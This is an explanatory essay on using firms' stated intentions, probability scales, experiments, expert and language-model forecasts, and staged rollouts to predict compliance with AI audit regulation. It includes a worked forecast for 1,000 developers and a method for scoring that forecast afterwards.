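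In its chapter on paperwork costs, the same handbook tells officials to assume that every firm complies, so that estimates from different departments are comparable. Its cost calculations also leave out how strictly each of the 27 member states will enforce a law. Applied to New York's hiring law, this method would have counted the cost of an audit for every covered employer, although students found only 14 audits among 267 employers. The method gives a useful estimate of what full compliance would cost, but officials need a separate forecast of what firms will do.

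In April 2026, the European Commission changed its approach to impact assessments with immediate effect and promised to revise the toolbox later (*A Simpler, Clearer and Better Enforced EU Rulebook*, 2026). Kergueno, Schmoland and colleagues (2026) object in *By invitation only*, a report for the anti-corruption group Transparency International EU, that the new approach sets no balance requirement for targeted consultations, in which officials choose whom to ask. If officials mostly invite large companies, they will learn little about how small ones would respond, however well they word the questions.

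In the United States, Circular A-4 from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) sets out how agencies should analyse rules. OMB replaced the 2003 text in 2023, then reinstated it in February 2025, according to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*. The circular's *Guidance on the Use of Stated Preference Methods* allows agencies to use hypothetical questions, but it is mainly about what people would pay for something, such as cleaner air, and contains little about whether a company would leave the country.

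One of OMB's checks is still useful for that question. OMB expects people to offer more money for more of a good, and doubts their answers if they don't. An official could similarly tell a random half of firms that an audit will cost €10,000 and the other half €100,000. If the same share of firms in each half say they would leave, they are probably expressing opposition to the rule rather than calculating what they would do.

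### How much a yes or no can reveal

Even honest, well-informed respondents can say one thing and later do another. In *The Use of Intentions Data to Predict Behavior*, the economist Charles Manski (1989) worked out how large this difference can be. He assumes the best case, in which people know the true probability that they will act and say yes only if it is at least 50%.

Suppose a share p of respondents say yes. Each of them has at least a 50% chance of acting, so between half of them and all of them will act. Each person who says no has at most a 50% chance, so between none and half of them will act. The lowest possible share of all respondents who act is therefore

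p × ½ + (1 − p) × 0 = p/2

and the highest is

p × 1 + (1 − p) × ½ = (1 + p)/2

In a survey, 16% of European start-ups said they would stop developing AI or relocate, which would imply that between 8% and 58% will do so. The range is 50 percentage points wide whatever share of firms says yes, because a yes could mean anything from a 51% chance to certainty, and a no could mean anything from no chance to 49%. If every firm thought it had a 51% chance of leaving, all of them would say yes and about half would leave. An analyst might accuse the other half of bluffing, even though every firm had answered correctly.

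If behaviour falls outside the bounds, the assumption behind them is wrong, because people either did not predict their own behaviour accurately or meant something else by "yes". The first three rows below come from Manski's paper, and the others apply his formula to the menthol and vaccine cases.

| Who was asked, and about what | Said yes | Bounds | Did it |
|---|---|---|---|
| American men a year after finishing school: taking academic courses | 43% | 22–72% | 33% |
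| The same men: taking vocational courses | 17% | 9–59% | 5% |
| American women in 1970: having more children (checked after five years) | 40.5% | 20–70% | 34.0% |
| Ontario menthol smokers: trying to quit | 14.5% | 7–57% | 29.1% |
| Ontario menthol smokers: smoking only non-menthols | 59.7% | 30–80% | 24.8% |
| Vaccine-hesitant American workers: quitting or seeking another job | 48% | 24–74% | about 4% |

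The vaccine case fails by the widest margin. Even if everyone at Houston Methodist Hospital who obtained an exemption or a deferral counted as leaving, the share leaving would be 20.5%, below the lower bound of 24%. However, the survey covered different people from the hospital's staff. It also counted people who said they would look for another job, so the failure is clear only if respondents meant that they would quit.

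After one month, the share of menthol smokers who had switched to non-menthols was outside the bounds based on their stated plans, but in later studies about half had switched, which is inside the bounds. A forecaster therefore has to choose the date on which the forecast will be checked before calculating anything.

Manski's bounds also depend on the assumption that the events that decide people's behaviour are mostly separate, so that bad luck for one respondent cancels good luck for another. Regulation often breaks this assumption, because a single event such as a court ruling affects every firm at once. Suppose that 1,000 firms each see a 40% chance that the regulator will interpret a rule strictly, and all would leave if it did. Asked whether they expect to leave, all of them would answer no, since leaving is less likely than staying. If the regulator then chose the strict interpretation,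 all 1,000 would leave, although the upper bound was 50%. A survey can reduce this problem by asking firms what they would do under each interpretation.

The same firm can also answer differently depending on how the question is worded. It would answer "What would you do if the rule applied today?" based on what it knows now, but its answer to "What do you expect to do when the rule applies?" can allow for what it may learn later, such as the price of audits. Manski concludes that the second kind of question predicts behaviour better.

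### Asking for a probability

Asking people how likely they are to do something recovers much of the information lost in a yes-or-no answer. In the 1960s the economist F. Thomas Juster asked American households to rate their chance of buying on a scale from 0 (almost no chance) to 10 (practically certain). In *Consumer Buying Intentions and Purchase Probability* (1966), he found that these ratings explained roughly twice as much of the variation in car buying as ordinary stated intentions did.

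Unlike a yes-or-no question, the scale counts people who would say no but might act anyway. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 firms give a 60% chance of withdrawing a product, 300 give 20% and 600 give 2%. In a yes-or-no survey, only the first 100 would say they will withdraw. Adding up the probabilities gives 60 + 60 + 12 = 132 expected withdrawals, 72 of them from firms that would have said no.

If people report accurate probabilities, their average gives a single estimate of the share who will act, rather than a range 50 points wide. Manski (2004) argues for collecting such probabilities more widely, because economists otherwise have to guess what people expect. But a lobbyist can exaggerate a probability as easily as give a false yes. Someone who has never considered the question may also say 50% to mean "I don't know", so the survey should offer "don't know" as a separate answer.

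### Discounting by past follow-through

A forecaster can also reduce the stated share using follow-through rates from earlier cases. The earlier formula, pf + (1 − p)g, gives Manski's bounds when f, the follow-through rate, is between 50% and 100% and g, the share of people who said no but act anyway, is between 0% and 50%. If earlier cases justify narrower limits on f and g, the forecast range will be narrower too.

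It is hard to choose which earlier cases to take the follow-through rate from. The rate was about half for voluntary health behaviour but at most 8.5% for workers who threatened to leave over vaccines. If 16% of firms say they will relocate, the first rate implies that about 8% will, and the second implies at most about 1.4%. Neither figure includes firms that leave without announcing it.

Marketing research suggests that a discount applied to stated intentions for one kind of decision may not suit another. *On the Reliability and Predictive Validity of Purchase Intention Measures* re-analysed several sets of data and found that purchases rose in a straight line with stated intentions for durable goods, but that there was a threshold for branded packaged goods, so the same adjustment would not fit both. Sun and Morwitz (2010), in *Stated intentions and purchase behavior*, correct separately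 for systematic bias in people's answers and for changes in their intentions before they buy. A single discount combines the two, although only the bias would remain if officials repeated the survey just before the rule took effect.

Apple and Meta have both carried out plans to withhold a product in Europe, so forecasters may need to discount such plans less than threats to leave a country.

### Raising the stakes, and asking about others

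People may answer more carefully if they believe their answer will affect a decision. In *Is Hypothetical Bias Universal?* (2006), the economist Robert Johnston surveyed people in a Rhode Island village about paying for a public water supply, compared their answers with a later binding referendum, and found no significant exaggeration.

This remedy could make a survey about exit worse. A villager who wants the water supply at the stated price has no reason to lie, but a firm with no plan to leave may still say that it will, and it has more to gain from saying so if it expects officials to listen. Officials would have to give firms a reason to answer truthfully, for example by requiring a director to sign the answer, or by letting firms reserve places with auditors in return for a deposit. Paying a deposit is a small step towards complying, so it is better evidence than a promise.

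Firms may be more candid about what other firms will do than about their own plans, particularly when the behaviour is illegal. Galesic and colleagues (2018), in *Asking about social circles improves election predictions*, found that asking voters how their friends and family planned to vote improved forecasts of the 2016 American and 2017 French presidential elections. Part of the improvement comes from gathering information about people the survey does not reach.

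But respondents have to know the people they are describing, as the executives did when they predicted their customers' reactions to the GDPR. Several respondents may also describe the same evader, so a survey on AI audits should ask what share of similar firms would go unaudited, not whether the respondent knows of a firm that would.

### Comparing versions of a rule

Officials often want to know which of two draft regulations would do less damage, and a survey may be better at ranking the drafts than at predicting the damage from either one. In a vignette experiment, respondents react to short descriptions whose details vary at random. In a paired conjoint experiment, they see two descriptions side by side and choose between them.

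*Validating Vignette and Conjoint Survey Experiments Against Real-World Behavior* (Hainmueller, Hangartner and Yamamoto, 2015) compared both designs with real votes in Switzerland. Some Swiss municipalities used to vote on whether individual foreign residents should become citizens, after sending voters a leaflet about each applicant. The researchers gave Swiss respondents similar descriptions of invented applicants, then compared how much each characteristic, such as country of origin, affected the survey answers and the earlier votes. On average, the effects in the paired conjoint design were within two percentage points of those in the votes.

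The German study of apprenticeships described earlier found a poor match between employers' survey answers and their treatment of applicants. One likely reason the Swiss survey did better is that it closely resembled the real task, in which voters also read a short description and chose yes or no, with little at stake for them personally. A firm deciding whether to withdraw a product goes through a much longer process, so the Swiss result is an optimistic guide to how well surveys about AI rules predict behaviour.

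Still, a conjoint experiment could vary the price of an audit, the size of the fine and the exemption for small firms. If 20% of firms say they would withdraw under one draft and 30% under another, officials shouldn't rely on either figure, but they have some evidence that more firms would withdraw under the second. Exaggeration cancels out if it is equal for both drafts, as it could be between the groups of American managers, but not if firms exaggerate more about the draft they dislike.

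### Forecasts from experts and from language models

Experts can forecast firms' responses without asking the firms. DellaVigna and Pope (2018), in *Predicting Experimental Results*, asked academic experts to predict how hard people would work at a simple task under 15 different incentives. The average forecast was close to the results and more accurate than 96% of the individual forecasts. But the experts were no better than non-experts at ranking the incentives.

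Ranking is hard in real settings too. In *Megastudies improve the impact of applied behavioural science* (2021), Milkman and colleagues tested 54 programmes for getting members of an American gym chain to exercise more, and independent judges failed to predict which would work best. An official could therefore average the forecasts of a dozen people who know the industry, but use an experiment to choose between drafts.

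Researchers have also begun to use large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, to simulate survey respondents. The results depend on what they are compared with. In *LLMs Reproduce Human Purchase Intent via Semantic Similarity Elicitation of Likert Ratings*, Maier, Aslak and colleagues (2025) gave models 57 consumer surveys about personal care products that 9,300 people had answered. The models reproduced the ratings about 90% as reliably as the same people would have if surveyed twice.

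That is a good result for a company that wants to replace the survey, but the study compared the models with stated intentions, not with purchases. A model that perfectly imitated the survey answers of employers in the Milwaukee hiring study would have reproduced their errors.

Models are less accurate at imitating particular people. *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) built a simulated copy of each participant from that person's earlier answers, then compared the copies with the people in 19 studies. Across 164 outcomes, the correlation between people's answers and their copies' answers averaged only about 0.2, and the copies' answers varied less. This lack of variety is a serious problem for forecasting exit, since the firms that leave are likely to be unusual.

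These tests are from 2025, and newer models may do better. To show that a model predicts behaviour, researchers would need to compare its forecast for a rule with what firms later did. Past rules are a poor test, because the results may be in the model's training data. If officials ask a model about the EU's high-risk duties now, they can check its forecast in 2028.

### Pilots and staggered introduction

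A pilot lets officials observe behaviour before a rule applies to the whole industry. One form is the regulatory sandbox, where a regulator lets selected firms test new products under supervision, often with some rules relaxed. The European Commission handbook suggests using sandbox results in impact assessments, but warns that they may not hold in the wider market. A sandbox will also contain few firms that plan to evade the rule, because firms apply to join. Where rules are relaxed, officials can't observe how firms respond to strict ones.

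Introducing the rule in stages gives a better test. Suppose a government chooses 500 of 1,000 firms by lot to start a year early. After that year, 8% of the early group have withdrawn a product, compared with 2% of the others. That six-point difference would mean about 60 extra withdrawals if the rule covered all 1,000 firms, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 33 to 87. This estimate could be too high, because the later group may have gained customers from firms that withdrew products, which would have kept some of its own products on the market.

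Parliaments may refuse to assign legal duties at random. They could instead phase a rule in by size or type of firm, but those groups would also differ in other ways. In its April 2026 plan, the European Commission promised to systematically consider testing and phasing in major new obligations. A good behavioural experiment takes at least five or six months, according to the toolbox, so officials have to start it before they write the impact assessment.

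### What intention surveys do well

A survey of intentions is often the only evidence officials can get while a rule can still change. It can also reveal confusion about the rule, which doesn't need to be discounted like a stated intention because it describes the present. The finding that 48.5% of Korean AI start-ups didn't know the details of a law due to start within a month was useful even though it didn't predict how they would respond.

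Surveys can also uncover responses that officials haven't thought of, if the questionnaire leaves room for them. The start-up that considered giving up its brain-pressure software to concentrate on music described a response that the multiple-choice options left out. An official who hears this from one firm can ask others about it. If the EPA had asked car manufacturers how they would meet its limits on painting fumes, some might have mentioned changing the paint. The answers would not have shown how many plants would do so, but the agency could have estimated the cost of that option too.

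Most of these benefits come from open questions and from comparing answers, so officials lose them if they ask only "will you comply?"

### A worked forecast for 1,000 developers

Suppose a government plans to require an annual independent audit of any AI software that screens applications for jobs, loans or rented homes. An audit costs €20,000, and the developer must publish the result. Officials have a list of 1,000 developers that sell such software in the country. They want to know what those developers will be doing one year after the rule takes effect.

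They first fix the denominator as all 1,000 developers on the list, so a withdrawal by a firm that starts selling later won't count. The survey asks what each product does and how customers use it, so that the officials can judge for themselves whether the rule covers it. They find that it covers all 1,000. Then the survey asks what each firm expects to do within the year, and every firm answers:

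- 200 expect to withdraw the product.
- 80 expect to redesign it so that the rule no longer applies.
- 180 think, wrongly, that the rule doesn't cover them.
- 513 expect to have an audit.
- 27 accept that they are covered but don't expect to have one.

In a real survey many firms would not reply, and the ones that did might be the most worried. If only 300 had answered, and 20% of them expected to withdraw compared with 5% of the other 700, the share for the whole industry would be 9.5%. Officials should telephone a sample of the firms that didn't answer before going further.

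**Withdrawal.** In an ordinary year, 2% of these developers withdraw their product anyway. With inspections, the officials assume that between 10% and 50% of the firms that announced a withdrawal will go through with it. The low figure is close to the ceiling in the vaccine case, and the high one is typical of voluntary behaviour. Among the other 800 they assume a rate between 2%, the normal rate, and 6%. The forecast is then between

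200 × 0.10 + 800 × 0.02 = 36

and

200 × 0.50 + 800 × 0.06 = 148

About 20 of these firms would have withdrawn without the rule, so the rule would cause between 16 and 128 withdrawals. Manski's bounds would give 100 to 600 withdrawals in total. The officials go lower because his assumption failed for threats to leave a job, but using a lower range is a judgement, and they should say so. If the regulator only responds to complaints, firms have less reason to leave, so the officials assume that 5% to 20% of the 200 and 2% to 3% of the 800 withdraw, which gives 26 to 64 withdrawals in total.

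**Scope, compliance and evasion.** The officials make separate assumptions for the remaining steps. Each row applies only to the firms left after the row above.

| Step | If the regulator only answers complaints | If the regulator inspects |
|---|---|---|
| Redesign the product to escape the rule | 2–8% | 5–20% |
| Accept that the rule covers them | 50–75% | 80–95% |
| Have an audit | 50–80% | 80–95% |

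With the low figures in the first column, half of firms accept that they are covered and half of those have an audit, so 25% are audited. This is close to the New York result, where about 26% of the estimated users of hiring software had an audit. There is less evidence for the inspection figures. Inspectors can tell firms that they are covered, and Houston's mandate shows that many reluctant people comply when they would lose their job for refusing, but a hospital can check its own staff more easily than a regulator can check software.

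Multiplying the steps gives the following forecast, rounded to the nearest ten firms except for the literal answers.

| After one year | Survey answers taken literally | Complaints only | Inspections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withdrew the product | 200 | 30–60 | 40–150 |
| Redesigned it to escape the rule | 80 | 20–80 | 40–190 |
| Unaudited, and think they are exempt | 180 | 220–480 | 30–180 |
| Audited | 513 | 220–570 | 440–830 |
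| Unaudited, and know they are covered | 27 | 90–360 | 30–170 |

Each row's range combines the lowest or the highest values at every step, so the ends are unlikely. The European Commission handbook recommends a fuller method, in which a computer draws a value for each uncertain input thousands of times and records the results. Most results would fall well inside these ranges. The handbook also warns against the false confidence that comes from quantifying everything. That warning applies here because repeated draws don't make a guessed input more accurate.

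Audits would cost developers between €4.4 million and €11.4 million a year if the regulator only responded to complaints, and between €8.8 million and €16.6 million if it inspected. The estimate assuming full compliance is €20 million. None of these figures includes the cost of redesigning software or the loss to customers whose supplier has left.

With inspections and midpoint values, the calculation gives about 610 audits. Changing withdrawals from the lowest to the highest figure alters this by only about 75, while dropping inspections reduces it by about 240. For forecasting the number of audits, the assumption about inspections therefore deserves more research than the one about how many firms would leave.

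The audit count may understate how much withdrawals matter to customers. Suppose the ten largest developers serve 70% of customers. If all 148 withdrawals in the highest forecast came from the 990 smaller firms, and those leaving had the average market share for that group, about 4.5% of customers would lose their supplier. The departure of one developer with 15% of the market would affect more than three times as many. A survey percentage is no help in forecasting what ten firms will do, so officials should interview each of them and ask for the budget, date and board decision behind any plan to leave.

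### Scoring the forecast

The officials should publish the table and its assumptions before the rule begins, so that nobody can adjust the forecast afterwards. Under the European Commission handbook, officials should use the same indicators before and after a law takes effect, and write any data collection they will need into the law itself. This rule would therefore need a public register of products on sale, with the date of each audit and each withdrawal. The register wouldn't show why a firm has no audit, so inspectors would also need to visit a random sample of unaudited developers and find out which had redesigned their product, which thought they were exempt and which knew they were covered.

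The officials should count after one year, the period the forecast covered, and again after three to catch firms that left later or gave up on audits. Withdrawals among similar developers outside the rule would show whether 2% was still the normal rate. If the officials left a random 200 of the 1,000 out of the first survey, they could also check whether answering the questions had changed what firms did.

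Officials should first check whether each count fell inside its range for the enforcement that the regulator carried out. A wide enough range will always contain the result, so they should also check whether the survey improved on a simple guess. If firms gave probabilities, officials can compare the survey with the guess using the Brier score, where lower is better. The score is the average, over all firms, of the squared difference between the stated probability of withdrawing and the outcome, which is 1 if the firm withdrew and 0 if it stayed. A firm that said 30% scores 0.09 if it stayed and 0.49 if it withdrew.

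If 60 of the 1,000 firms withdrew, a forecaster who had given every firm the normal 2% chance would score 0.058. The survey would have added nothing to what the official knew about which firms would withdraw unless the firms' own probabilities scored lower. Either way, matching each answer to what the firm did would give f and g for every response, so the next assessment could use rates from AI developers instead of nurses and smokers.
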